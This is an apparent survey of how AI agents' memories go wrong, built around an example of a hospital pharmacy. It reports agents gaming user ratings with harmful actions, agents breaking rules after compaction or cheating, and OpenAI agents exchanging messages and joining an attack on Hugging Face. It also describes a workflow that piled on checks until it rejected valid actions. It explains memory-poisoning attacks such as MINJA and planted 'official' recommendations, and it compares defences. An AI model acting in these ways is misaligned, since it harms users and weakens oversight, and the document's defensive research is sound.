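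Li and colleagues wrote every scenario in the live trials as fiction, which let them fix in advance what was true and who had copied whom. The rates therefore measure how the rules behave in invented situations with a known proportion of traps, not how often a hospital's record would go wrong. The comparisons of copies rest on only ten configurations per family for each kind of copy, and Claude Opus 5 decided which proposals counted as false. On a sample of 120, it agreed 87% of the time with a person who had not seen its labels. The broad pattern, that each rule can be beaten by some form of second source, seems more reliable than any single percentage.

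### Keeping a record of descent

If every entry recorded what it was derived from, software could avoid guessing from the wording which entries are copies. He and Yu (2026) propose such a design, called typed provenance, in *Stored Is Not Supported*. It stores evidence and claims as points in a graph, with an arrow from each item to anything derived from it. An item with no incoming arrow is a root, such as an imported document, a signed message or a sensor log.

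To test whether two items are independent, the software follows the arrows backwards from each and collects the roots that the operator's policy recognises. Call the two sets R₁ and R₂. The items count as independent only if neither set is empty and the sets have no member in common:

R₁ ≠ ∅, R₂ ≠ ∅, and R₁ ∩ R₂ = ∅

In the pharmacy, the extracted sentence about the 2019 case report and the one-line ward entry would both trace back to that report. Both have the root set {2019 report}, so they count as one source, however different their wording. A trial at another hospital would have a separate root. A review that drew on both the trial and the case report would have the root set {trial, 2019 report} and would not count as independent of either. This is strict, since the review may contain much that the case report did not, but any error would be to undercount the support for a claim.

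The test can only use arrows that somebody recorded. If the newsletter copied the drug-information site before the agent downloaded either, both pages may enter the graph as roots, and the software will treat them as fully independent. Arrows may be missing even inside one system. In the Correlated Promotion Benchmark, agents had instructions to name any shared entry their claim relied on, but most of the false proposals from Llama's agents were restatements that cited nothing. A builder would do better to have the software log what each agent read than to rely on the agent's own account, though the log would not show which of the twenty entries on the screen the agent used.

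The graph also records each item's type. Some items are observations or reports that the system can attribute to someone. Others, such as interpretations and recorded beliefs, derive from earlier items. The rest are guesses a model makes from its training, unchecked search results and hypotheses, none of which anyone has verified. He and Yu forbid any step that turns an unverified item into an observation or an attributed report. No policy may classify a new entry as either one if even one of the items behind it is a guess. A model's guess can become a hypothesis, but the original guess stays in the graph unchanged.

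New roots must also pass a check. An item can enter as an observation only if it has a verified capture path, including the device and the time. A message from an authenticated colleague can enter as a report of what she said, but never as an observation of what she described. These rules would let the pharmacy's record include "a 2019 report describes one patient who appeared to tolerate A with B", but would stop the agent from recording "A and B observed to be safe" based on its own inference. The ban covers only the two most trusted headings, so the hospital would still have to decide when a hypothesis may become a recorded belief.

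He and Yu designed the system for statements about the agent, its user and their dealings, such as "you asked me to share this". Its formal guarantee does not cover general knowledge about drugs. The pharmacy could borrow the test for independent roots but would have to write its own policy for what counts as enough medical evidence.

As a first check, He and Yu wrote 24 cases by hand. In 19, the system should withhold or qualify a statement, for example because both sources trace back to the same origin or a permission has expired. In the other five, the statement is properly supported. Typed provenance released none of the 19 without a qualification and kept all five supported statements. A rule that treated anything stored as usable released all 19, and a rule based only on source labels released 18.

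This shows that the program follows its specification on cases that its designers chose. The test used no language model, so nobody yet knows how well one would turn ordinary sentences into the structured claims that the rules need. The program also worked from lists of roots that He and Yu had filled in, rather than tracing a full graph. A real agent's paraphrase with half its sources missing would be much harder to handle.

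### Claims that outsiders plant

The sources in these examples are wrong by accident or because the experimenters made them wrong. Someone who wants an agent to recommend a certain product, or to open the wrong patient's file, may also plant a claim in its memory. Security researchers call this memory poisoning.

A claim planted in an agent's memory can cause harm long afterwards. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for such attacks, models an agent that writes to memory when a session ends and reads from it before the next begins, so a claim from session 5 can return in session 6 or not until session 40. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* gives an example from the security company Forcepoint in which an assistant reads a planted claim about an "official" travel agency and recommends the agency a month later, when its user's flight is cancelled.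 By then the web page containing the claim may be gone, and the user has no reason to connect the advice with it.

The danger extends beyond laboratory agents. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) reports that outside content got ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to store invented memories about their users, and that these memories could influence later answers and tool use. Warnings in the models' instructions helped inconsistently. When given one planted example and one ordinary one, a detector that examined a model's internal activity ranked the planted one as more suspicious 93% to 99% of the time. But detectors did not transfer well between models, and a hospital that rents its model usually cannot see the model's internal activity.

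#### How well such attacks work

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) showed that an ordinary user of a shared agent could use an attack called MINJA to plant records in the agent's memory without access to the memory itself. On average, 98.2% of attempts got a record into memory, and 76.8% of attacks led the agent to the reasoning the attacker wanted. The agents were built on GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the test conditions favoured the attacker.

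In January 2026, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues repeated the attack on an agent that answers questions about health records (*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*). When the agent's memory started empty, the attack led GPT-4o-mini to the wrong patient's data in 62% of attempts and Llama-3.1-8B in 53%. When the memory started with six legitimate entries, two of them about the patient in question, the success rate fell to about 7% for GPT-4o-mini and to zero for Llama, because the agent now found good examples along with the bad ones.

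The attack's success rate rose again when the agent retrieved more entries for each question. With ten entries instead of three, the attack succeeded in 38% of attempts on GPT-4o-mini and 27% on Llama. Retrieving more entries normally improves answers, so builders have to weigh better answers against greater exposure to the attack. For Llama, the planted text reached the agent nearly every time, even when the attack failed. Those entries stayed in memory and could still affect the answer to a later question for which the agent had no good example.

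Sunil and colleagues expect the attack to be even harder in a real hospital, where the memory would be much larger. That is plausible, but their experiment used one pair of patients and six entries. In a later test on a similar agent, also with GPT-4o-mini and a memory shared between users, the same attack sent 67% of the targeted questions to the wrong patient when there was no defence. The two set-ups differ in too many ways to say which is closer to a hospital, and neither number should be taken as the rate to expect in one.

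#### What defences cost

Sunil and colleagues also tried a trust score between 0 and 1, with a cut-off below which the system would not store an entry. With GPT-4o-mini as the scorer, the system rejected all 23 entries that reached it, so it stored nothing, harmful or otherwise. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it stored 82 of 151 entries, and 54 of the 82 were planted. All 82 had the highest possible score of 1.0, so raising the cut-off could not have kept the planted entries out. These failures occurred even though the score took into account whether the agent's answer matched the known correct answer, which a hospital would not have at hand.

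Forcepoint's proposal, as TechRadar describes it, also uses a risk score, which rises when a text is meant to shape future behaviour or introduces an unfamiliar supplier. Each entry also carries its source, the type of source, and a note of whether a user confirmed it. If a new entry contradicts an old one, the system holds it back and asks the user. TechRadar concludes that scoring makes poisoning harder but doesn't change how an agent treats whatever gets through. The contradiction check also works only if there is already an entry to compare against, and the pharmacy had none for A and B when the agent first proposed one.

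### Labels for what a source may establish

Defences that try to spot bad content have trouble catching a planted claim that is calm, consistent and free of instructions. *SAFE-Mem* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from which questions each kind of source is entitled to settle. Its system gives every claim three labels.

The *kind* is what the claim would do if the agent adopted it. From least to most binding on the agent, the kinds are a description (a report of what some source asserted), an attribute (a fact about someone or something), a preference, a rule and a permission. The *authority* is the highest kind that the source may establish, which depends on the channel the words arrived through. A user's own messages can establish any kind of claim, including a permission, while web pages, emails and documents can establish only a description. The *scope* is the set of people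 the authority covers.

The system ranks each claim by its kind and by its source's authority, and gives it the lower of the two levels. If a supplier's email reads "your hospital has approved A with B on all wards", the claim is a permission, but a supplier can establish only a description, so the system treats it as a description. For each request, the system works out what level of claim the answer needs and whom it concerns. It can then use the email to help answer "What did the supplier write?" but not to decide whether the wards may order the drugs. The agent's own answers take the lowest authority of the material behind them, so the agent cannot raise the email's authority by summarising it.

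This defence separates storing a claim from letting the agent use it. In tests on GPT-4o-mini, the system stored 57.6% of planted claims, but only 2.8% reached the agent when it handled the request the attacker was targeting, compared with 55.7% without the defence.

The table shows the range of results across four models tested on MPBench, a collection of attacks on memory. "Attack success" is how often the agent endorsed or acted on the planted claim after an attack, and "requests kept" is how often it later honoured an explicit request to remember something.

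| Defence | Attack success (%) | Requests kept (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.9–49.8 | 71.5–79.5 |
| A-MemGuard, which checks consistency | 7.1–41.0 | 56.2–73.5 |
| TMA-NM, which withholds everything derived from outside content | 0.5–2.7 | 2.0–9.6 |
| SAFE-Mem | 1.5–6.2 | 83.1–86.3 |

TMA-NM blocks slightly more attacks on most models, but it discards nearly everything its users ask it to keep, because most such requests come with a document or a web page. SAFE-Mem sorts the input sentence by sentence and can keep the user's part. Repeating a claim makes little difference to SAFE-Mem, because it gives five web pages no more authority than one. With five reworded copies of a planted claim, attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 68.1% of the time against A-MemGuard, up from 36.0% with three copies, and at most 7.5% of the time against SAFE-Mem.

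Scope matters when the attacker is a legitimate user of the same memory, as in MINJA. A health-records agent using SAFE-Mem still drafted a query for the wrong patient in 72.4% of the targeted questions. None of these queries ran, because SAFE-Mem checks where the patient number came from before a tool call, and each number came only from another user's entries. Without the scope label, 44.4% ran. Giving each user a separate memory also stopped the attack, but it removed 71.4% of the entries that ordinary questions would have drawn on, compared with 2.0% for SAFE-Mem.

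SAFE-Mem's weakest result was on documents that only suggest something about the user. It avoided asserting the suggestion in only about half of these cases, compared with 35% to 46% for an undefended agent. A language model scored all the answers on MPBench and agreed with people on 83.5% of a sample, so small differences between defences may not be meaningful.

SAFE-Mem uses "authority" in the same sense as Ding and colleagues, not to mean that a source is likely to be right. A careful trial and an advertisement both come from outside, and both can establish only a description. If a pharmacist types that A and B are safe, her statement has full authority over her own requests even if she is wrong. Li, Kang and colleagues say that the system cannot stop attacks that rely on a false fact and don't borrow anybody's authority. In the pharmacy, the labels would protect declared facts, such as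 who may approve an order, but claims about the chemistry would need some other test.

#### What a person can confirm

SAFE-Mem raises a claim's authority only when the user explicitly asks for it to be remembered, and only as far as the request goes. In tests that paired genuine requests with planted documents, the requests raised the authority of the user's own claim in 90% to 94% of cases and that of the planted claim in none of 498. Forged requests inside a document did not raise a claim's authority either.

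If the assistant suggests remembering a web page's recommendation and the user agrees, the recommendation still gains whatever authority her request names. The tests involved no real users, so they don't measure how often this would happen on a busy ward. A pharmacy that asked for confirmation of every entry would probably cause the prompt fatigue that Frazier and Joseph expected.

Asking a person to confirm a claim works best when it concerns something she already knows, such as her own preferences or what she has authorised. For a claim about two drugs, a pharmacist is a better judge than the software only if the screen shows her the evidence. If the prompt reads "A + B: safe together. Save?", she can do little but trust the agent. A prompt that reads "one patient, six weeks, heart rhythm not monitored throughout" takes a few seconds longer to read but gives her a reason to reject the claim.

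## How accumulated memory changes what a system does

Even if the pharmacy admits only accurate entries, its agent may behave differently as the record grows, without anyone editing a rule or approving a new version. An October 2026 column in Mint warns that an agent's working policy can shift through ordinary use. It cites three experiments, which concern agents that copy their earlier work, personal preferences that leak into tool settings, and rules that disappear when software shortens a long conversation.

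### Copying earlier work

Many agents store finished tasks and retrieve the most similar ones as examples when a new request comes in. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that the more a new task resembled the retrieved one, the more the new output resembled the old output. This helps when the old output was right, but if it was wrong, the agent tends to repeat the error, and the repeated error may then go into memory as another example.

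The experiment used three agents, mostly running on GPT-4o-mini. One answers clinicians' questions about health records, one plans a car's path, and one identifies attacks on networked devices. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent got right under different rules for what to store.

| What the agent adds to memory | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
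| Every finished task | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Tasks that a language model approves | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Tasks whose output matches the known answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

Storing everything did worse than storing nothing new, although the difference on network attacks was only about three tasks in 1,200. The strictest filter more than doubled the health-records agent's accuracy. That filter stands in for a careful human reviewer, but it had the correct answer to every task, which a hospital would not have. The language-model filter was more realistic. It helped a lot with health records, but the driving agent did worse with it than when storing nothing new.

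An example can also pass on a claim that nobody wrote down. If the pharmacy's agent drafted an order for A and B in April without asking for heart monitoring, it will probably leave monitoring out of a similar order in May. The claim that monitoring is unnecessary doesn't appear in any entry, so checking entries one by one won't find it.

Agents that share a message board can follow each other in a similar way. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. METR's August 2026 investigation found that the agents treated one another's messages as reasons to act. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. The investigators had to use AI to analyze the messages, so their account depends partly on how well that AI read them.

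### Preferences that leak into settings

A true, harmless memory can still push an agent towards a bad decision. For *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) wrote 105 scenarios in which an agent has a professional task, a software tool, and a few memories about its user's private life. In one, the user likes to skim novels, and the task is to merge a large product catalogue. The tool offers a "quick" check or a "comprehensive" one, and the user's reading habits are no reason to choose the quick one.

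Dabas and colleagues counted how many important settings the agent gave a worse value with memories than without them. With neutral memories, 5% to 12% of these settings were worse, depending on the model. With memories that showed a trait such as impatience or thrift, 38% to 83% were worse, and the share rose in all eight models.

The effect also appeared when the user mentioned the preference in conversation and a memory product selected what to keep. The three products tested often dropped the personal context and stored the preference as a general directive, leaving the agent without any indication that it came from somebody's leisure reading. The change is similar to the one that turned "one patient appeared to tolerate A with B" into "safe together".

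Mint's figure of 608 tools out of 6,062 comes from the same paper, and it is easy to misread. A language model scanned the descriptions of publicly listed tools and flagged 608 with settings that looked open to this kind of influence. Nobody had seen those tools fail in use. Dabas and colleagues then copied 50 flagged and 50 unflagged tools into a test environment and managed to cause drift in 42 and 3 of them. One changed a project containing code under health-privacy rules from private to public. If those rates held for the whole list, about 510 flagged tools and 330 unflagged ones would be vulnerable, so the scan may have missed many. (The second estimate rests on only three cases.)

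A language model rewrote the scenarios over several attempts to produce as much drift as possible, so they measure how bad the problem can get. How often it happens to ordinary users is unknown. When the researchers gave agents memories written for a different scenario, 85% of the effect remained for Gemini 3.1 Pro but only 41% for GPT-5.4. Much of the effect for GPT-5.4 therefore came from memories that closely matched the task's wording.

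Neither of the defences tested was enough. With an instruction to ignore irrelevant memories, GPT-5.4 chose worse settings 33% of the time instead of 50%, still far above the 7% with neutral memories. A separate model that filtered out irrelevant memories removed every harmful one in these scenarios, where private life and work were clearly separate. But on 50 harder cases, the filter kept only 61% of the useful memories and let through about 10% of the irrelevant ones.

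### Shortcuts that worked once

An agent that stores ratings along with its past actions can learn to pursue high ratings at its users' expense. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) use "misevolution" to mean harmful changes that arise without an attack as an agent modifies itself. They wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each giving the agent a history of earlier actions and feedback, followed by a new request. In one medical case, Gemini 2.5 Pro reassured a user with a gunshot wound and suggested deep breathing.

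None of the seven models tested behaved unsafely without a history of past actions and their ratings. In more than 60% of cases with such a history, models including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose actions that had earned good ratings in the past but harmed the user or the business. This shows that models will follow a misleading record of success, but the researchers wrote the histories themselves, so the test doesn't measure how often an agent would build up such a record in normal use.

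In a longer experiment, Shao and colleagues let the agent, running on Qwen2.5-72B, build its own record while it handled simulated customer-service requests for 100 rounds. They gave it ten test requests every ten rounds. Its safety was stable until round 60, when it collapsed. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as a way to earn high ratings. The experiment covered one model in one scenario, with only ten requests at each check, so the onset could come much earlier or later in another run. Still, a single well-rated mistake appears to have been enough to cause the change. The pharmacy has approved its agent's work 200 times without changes, and if the agent records each approval as a success, it could learn to skip a check without ever writing "no check needed".

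Memory can also weaken an agent's refusals even when nothing in it concerns safety. In another test, a coding agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B went through three rounds of software-repair tasks and derived strategies from its attempts. Shao and colleagues then asked it for harmful code. It refused 99.4% of requests without the strategies and 54.4% with them. The share of requests for which it produced what the attacker wanted rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. With the strategies, it neither refused nor succeeded on the remaining quarter of requests. The comparison agent had no memory at all, so the test cannot show whether these particular strategies caused the change or whether any long passage of coding advice would have done the same.

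The researchers also told agents to treat memories as references and decide independently. The coding agent's refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, and the average rate of unsafe behaviour in cases with misleading ratings fell from 71.8% to 51.4%. The instruction is very easy to add, but an agent that still acts unsafely in half of such cases is not ready for use in a hospital.

### Skills that no longer fit

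A stored skill carries assumptions from the task the agent wrote it for. In an example from Shao and colleagues, an agent wrote a tool to find personal information in customer data, using a fixed list of details such as names and phone numbers. The agent later used the same tool on medical data and left in ages and postal codes, which were not on the list but can help someone identify a patient.

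The same paper reports 25 pairs of tasks in which the first task gave the agent a reason to write a tool and the second was a situation where security mattered. Across eight models, the agents behaved unsafely in the second task 65.5% of the time. Sometimes the tool was faulty from the start, and sometimes it was sound but the agent left out a check that the new situation required. A hospital that reviewed each tool only once, when the agent saved it, would miss the second kind of failure.

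Agents can also lose abilities as they adapt. In *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) started with a workflow (a fixed series of steps and prompts) for simple customer-service tasks. They let GPT-5.1 rewrite it in response to failures on harder tasks, then tested it on both the simple and the harder tasks. GPT-5.1 kept adding checks. Each check was reasonable, since a malformed step can ruin a long task, but eventually the workflow rejected valid actions that looked slightly unusual and stopped tasks it could still have completed.

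The rewritten workflow completed 41.8% of the simple tasks and 23.9% of the harder ones. Another version, which GPT-5.1 wrote under instructions to preserve the original's main goals, output rules and precautions, completed 52.8% and 33.4%. These results suggest that some of the loss was avoidable and that preserving old abilities need not interfere with learning new ones, though they don't show how much either version lost compared with the original.

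Limited storage can have a similar effect. When Yu and colleagues moved an agent with a fixed-size skill library from geometry problems to number theory, new skills pushed out the geometry ones. Merging related skills preserved more of the geometry skills than deleting skills the current tasks didn't need.

### Changes to the weights

Some experimental agents go further and train their own weights, which most products leave unchanged during use. Shao and colleagues tested models that had trained on tasks the models had invented. Every model became less safe, even though the tasks contained nothing openly harmful. In the two models tracked over 200 training steps, safety declined gradually, in contrast to the service agent's sudden collapse. A computer-operating agent that had trained on its own failures began carrying out harmful instructions it used to refuse and stopped avoiding phishing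 websites. Extra safety training raised one model's rate of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before it started training itself.

Yu and colleagues offer a mathematical account of why learning one thing can damage another. Let *L*ₒₗd be the model's error on old tasks, and suppose the current weights make this error as small as it can be nearby. Training on a new task moves the weights by −ηg, where η is a small step size and g is the direction in which the new task's error rises fastest. At a minimum the old error has no slope, so what matters is how sharply it curves. If H is the table of numbers that describes this curvature, then

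change in *L*ₒₗd ≈ (η² / 2) gᵀHg

Suppose a model has only two weights, and its error on old tasks has a curvature of 4 along the first weight and 0 along the second. Moving the first weight by 0.1 raises that error by ½ × 0.1² × 4 = 0.02, while moving the second by the same amount leaves the error unchanged. The damage from learning a new task therefore depends both on how much the weights change and on whether old abilities rely on those weights.

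The remedy is to make changes to those weights expensive. Instead of minimising only the error on the new task, training minimises

*L*ₙₑw(θ) + (λ / 2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ⁰)²

Here θᵢ is a weight, θᵢ⁰ is its value before the update, and Fᵢ estimates how important the weight was for earlier tasks. A larger λ protects old abilities better but makes it harder for the model to learn new ones. The method can protect only what somebody included in the estimate of F. If the earlier tasks were all about drafting orders, nothing in the formula would protect the model's habit of refusing dangerous requests. The derivation also applies only loosely to workflows and skill libraries, because they are text and have no curvature to measure.

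### Rules lost in compression

A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once. When a session grows too long, the software usually has a model summarise it and continues from the summary, a step engineers call compaction. Compaction can remove instructions that the agent is supposed to follow, just as compressing the pharmacy's case report removed the doubts recorded in it.

In each test in *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026), an agent gets a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, does ordinary work that lengthens the session, and is then asked for something the rule forbids. No agent broke the rule while it was still in view. After one round of compression, agents broke it 30% of the time, with individual models ranging from 0% to 59%. The overall rates of 0% and 30% each come from 189 episodes, 27 for each of seven models. Mint reports these rates alongside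 a total of 1,323 episodes, which covers seven test conditions.

Violations rose by 50 percentage points for rules specific to an organisation, such as a spending limit of $100, but by only 6 points for widely shared norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. Models tend to follow the shared norms without being told. A hospital's rule about who needs a second signature at night is specific to that hospital, so an agent that loses the text of the rule has little other basis for following it.

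Chen tested whether omitting the rule from the summary caused models to break it. One model, GLM-5.1, broke the rule in 60% of tests when the summary omitted it and in none when Chen put it back. The model that wrote the summary mattered more than the model that acted on it. GLM broke the rule in one of 15 tests when it worked from its own summary, but in eight of 15 when it worked from DeepSeek's. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) similarly reports that, in high-risk situations, agents exceeded their limits in 87% of cases when the summary omitted the rules and in none when it kept them.

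Chen's summaries were deliberately short, which makes losses more likely. As the limit fell from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) covers longer and more realistic work. In one set of tasks, agents had to rebuild a program without copying the original, basing their code on it or using the internet. On average, the first summary dropped about one of these three rules, and the tenth dropped about two, even though the model had instructions to keep any constraints. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex lost 2.73.

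Yet this often didn't affect the agents' performance. For Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, compressing the session earlier or later made little difference to task scores, because an agent can reread its files to see how far it had got. Those files don't contain rules that existed only in the conversation. Some agents also cheated, but they started before the first compression, so losing the rules cannot explain why they began.

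Real users' sessions showed the same uneven loss. Across 44 coding sessions, summaries kept 81% of users' 269 instructions. They lost about 6% of requests for particular features, but 36% of instructions about how to work and 37% of instructions about what to leave alone. In the pharmacy, a summary might keep the order the agent is drafting but drop the instruction not to change the patient's other medicines.

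The simplest fix is to store the rules separately and insert them word for word after every compression. This brought violations back to 0% in Chen's main tests and added only about 47 tokens, or a few dozen words. Agents with the rule restored also completed 99% of permitted actions, so they had not simply become reluctant to act. The method cannot restore an expectation that staff share but never wrote down.

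### When memory helps

Agents can still do better with memory than without it. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) tested three models on simulated household tasks, online shopping and science experiments. On average, a standard agent with no memory of earlier tasks succeeded 40.6% of the time, and an agent that could look up raw records of its earlier attempts succeeded 53.5% of the time. Agents that stored rules and summaries derived from those records succeeded 49.0% of the time, and agents with both kinds of memory did hardly better, at 49.3%.

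Wang and colleagues' own design keeps the raw records, writes fresh advice for a task when it seems useful, and throws the advice away afterwards. It reached 59.9% and needed the fewest model calls of the four memory designs. When they changed it to save the advice for later, success fell by 3.3 to 28.0 percentage points in all four settings they compared.

Stored rules may bring back their own errors. A wrong rule influences what the agent does, the agent stores a record of its actions, and it later derives the same wrong rule from that record. The data show an association that fits this explanation but do not prove it. Discarding the rules still leaves part of the loop in place, because the records remain. For the pharmacy, discarding rules would mean keeping the case report and past orders and working out what they imply each time, instead of saving "orders of this class need no check".

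Choosing lessons more carefully may make it safer to keep them. In *UMEM*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) address the concern that agents fill their memory with details that mattered in only one case, so errors build up as the memory grows. They trained a small model to write lessons and judged each lesson by its effect on similar questions rather than on the one it came from. A lesson gained a point each time it corrected a wrong answer to a similar question and lost a point each time it made a right answer wrong. If the answer was right with or without the lesson, a shorter solution earned a small bonus.

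This raised GPT-5.1's success rate on simulated household tasks from 61.9% without memory to 82.8%. Other designs had much less predictable effects. ReMem, an earlier memory system, raised Qwen3-8B's score on competition mathematics from 51.7% to 61.7%, but lowered it from 62% to 15% on questions that require combining several facts. A hospital therefore cannot assume that a memory system that improves performance on one task won't worsen it on others.

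There is less evidence that memory improves safety, but Chen's tests provide some. Agents that never received a rule did what it prohibited in 47% of cases, while agents that still had the rule in view when they acted never did.

Mint's column recommends keeping an agent's mandate outside its memory and regularly retesting the agent on a set of its original tasks. The pharmacy could do both, provided the tests also cover requests the agent should refuse and checks it should not skip. The pharmacy would have to test often, since the customer-service agent was still behaving safely at round 50.

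## Correcting and withdrawing stored claims

In June, a patient who takes A and B together develops a dangerous heart rhythm. The pharmacist finds "A + B: safe together" in the record and deletes it. By then the agent has copied the claim into a summary for the heart ward, written an ordering routine that skips the interaction check for this pair, and drafted orders for 14 patients, most of which staff have approved. Deleting the line doesn't correct the summary or the routine, or cancel the orders. The agent may also put the line back if it searches the literature again next week, finds the same 2019 case report and draws the same conclusion.

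Ding and colleagues point out that nothing in a language-model agent prevents the contents of a deleted record from surviving in material derived from it. An old summary can override new evidence because the search software ranks it higher. To correct a claim fully, the hospital has to find everything that depends on it, work out which items have other support, and deal with orders that staff have already carried out.

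### Keeping the reasons with the beliefs

In 1979 the computer scientist Jon Doyle described a truth maintenance system, a program that runs beside a reasoning program and records the reasons for each of its beliefs. Every belief has one or more justifications, and each justification lists the other beliefs it relies on. A belief is "in" if at least one of its justifications holds and "out" otherwise. When a belief goes out, the system rechecks every belief that relied on it, then the beliefs that relied on those, until nothing more changes.

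A justification can also list beliefs that must be out. The pharmacy's claim has such a justification, because the agent inferred the claim from one report and the absence of a warning. "A + B: safe together" is in if "one patient appeared to tolerate A with B" is in and "a source warns against A with B" is out.

Once somebody records the June case as a warning, the system marks the claim "out" without anyone having to delete it. If doctors later traced the patient's heart rhythm to another cause, the pharmacist could withdraw the warning, and the system would mark the claim "in" again. This is useful but also risky, because one patient was poor evidence to begin with. Despite its name, a truth maintenance system checks only whether the recorded reasons hold, not whether they are good reasons.

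The program also has to reject beliefs whose only support is each other. Suppose the agent drafts orders because of the safety claim, and in April it notes, based on those orders, that "A with B is standard practice here". In May it adds this note as a second reason for the claim. If the case report is then withdrawn, the claim and the note still support each other, and a program that checked only whether each had a remaining reason would keep both. Doyle's program accepts a belief only if its reasons lead back to something that doesn't depend on the belief itself.

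Doyle (1992), in *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision*, calls this the foundations approach, in which an agent holds a belief if and only if it has a satisfactory reason for that belief. In the rival coherence approach, the test is whether the beliefs fit together, and its best-known form does not use recorded reasons.

### Rules for giving up a belief

That theory comes from *On the logic of theory change* (1985) by Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, and philosophers call it AGM after their initials. It represents an agent's beliefs as a set of sentences, K, that includes everything that follows logically from them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) describes its three operations. *Expansion*, K + p, adds a claim p with its consequences and removes nothing. *Contraction*, K ÷ p, removes p without adding anything. *Revision*, K * p, adds p and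 removes whatever conflicts with it.

The pharmacy has to know whether it is contracting or revising. If staff learn only that nobody monitored the 2019 patient's heart throughout, they should stop believing that A and B are safe, but they have no reason yet to believe that the drugs are dangerous. That calls for contraction. An official warning calls for revision, which first gives up the opposite claim and then adds the new one:

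K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

AGM sets six basic rules, or postulates, for contraction.

| Postulate | Condition | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K ÷ p contains all its own consequences | The agent still believes whatever follows from what is left |
| Success | p is not in K ÷ p, unless p is a logical truth | The claim really goes, and nothing that remains implies it |
| Inclusion | K ÷ p ⊆ K | Giving up a claim adds no new ones |
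| Vacuity | If p is not in K, then K ÷ p = K | Giving up a claim the agent never held changes nothing |
| Extensionality | If p and q are logically equivalent, then K ÷ p = K ÷ q | The wording of the claim makes no difference |
| Recovery | K ⊆ (K ÷ p) + p | Putting the claim back restores everything that went with it |

The pharmacist's deletion fails Success, because the ward summary still implies that A and B are safe.

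The theory also shows how to carry out a contraction. Suppose a system stores the beliefs "the March search covered all the relevant literature" and "if the March search covered all the relevant literature, A and B are safe together". These imply that A and B are safe together, so withdrawing that claim requires giving up at least one of them, and either would be enough. Alchourrón and colleagues find every subset of the beliefs that is as large as it can be without implying the claim, choose the best of these subsets, and keep the beliefs that all the chosen subsets share. They proved that the operations built this way are exactly the ones that satisfy the six postulates.

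The standard for "best" has to come from outside the logic. Gärdenfors later proposed ranking beliefs by how useful they are for explanation and inquiry, and giving up the lowest-ranked first. In this example, a pharmacist would presumably give up the belief about the search. If nobody ranks the two beliefs, the method treats both parts as equally good, and because the parts have nothing in common, the agent loses both beliefs.

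#### What critics object to

Philosophers dispute recovery more than any other postulate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a reader who learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then discovers that the book is a novel and stops believing that she had any child. A reliable source later tells him that she did have a child. Under recovery, he would again believe that she had both a son and a daughter, even though his only source for that was the novel.

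The same thing could happen in a hospital. A fraudulent study might report that drugs A and B are safe together in adults and in children, and the pharmacy might then withdraw the claim that they are safe in either group. If a sound trial later showed that they are safe in at least one group, but which one was not yet public, an agent that followed Recovery would go back to believing that the combination is safe in children.

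Revision has its own Success postulate, which requires the agent to accept every new claim it receives. In a shared record, this would let a claim from a planted web page displace a trial result. Later versions of the theory drop this requirement. In credibility-limited revision, for instance, the agent revises its beliefs only if the new claim belongs to a set of credible claims. The pharmacy's admission test would have to define that set.

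AGM is also hard to run on a computer. Its belief sets contain all their own consequences, so they are infinite. Almeida and Casals (2026) report in *From Doyle to AGM* that exact revision is generally co-NP-complete, so no known method stays fast in the worst case as the number of beliefs grows. Practical systems therefore work on a belief base, a finite list of the beliefs an agent holds without deriving them from others. If a derived belief loses its support in the list, it disappears automatically.

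It then matters a great deal which beliefs the list treats as basic and which as derived. One record might hold "the 2019 report is sound" and "A and B are safe together", while another holds "the 2019 report is sound" and "if the 2019 report is sound, A and B are safe together". Both imply the same things. But if the hospital learns that the report is unsound, the first record still contains the safety claim, while the second no longer implies it. The pharmacy's agent turned the second kind of record into the first when it shortened its notes to one line.

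Pollock and Gillies, in *Belief Revision and Epistemology*, argue that a theory that looks only at beliefs and the logical relations between them cannot work, because it leaves out the arguments that support the beliefs and how new information can defeat those arguments. This objection applies to the pharmacy because "safe" never followed logically from one case report, so logic alone can't show that the claim depended on the report.

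*On the Relation Between the Coherence and Foundations Theories of Belief Revision* proves that AGM and the foundations approach are mathematically equivalent. But a builder who doesn't store reasons must put the same information into the ranking that determines which beliefs are given up first. With thousands of entries, it is probably easier to have the agent save a link to the source when it writes each one.

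### Withdrawing the claim about A and B

If the pharmacy's agent had saved such links, its record would form a graph like the one below, and the pharmacist could start at the safety claim and follow the links forward. (The check for independent sources follows them backwards.)

| Item | What it rests on | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 case report | Nothing else in the record | It stays, as a description of one patient |
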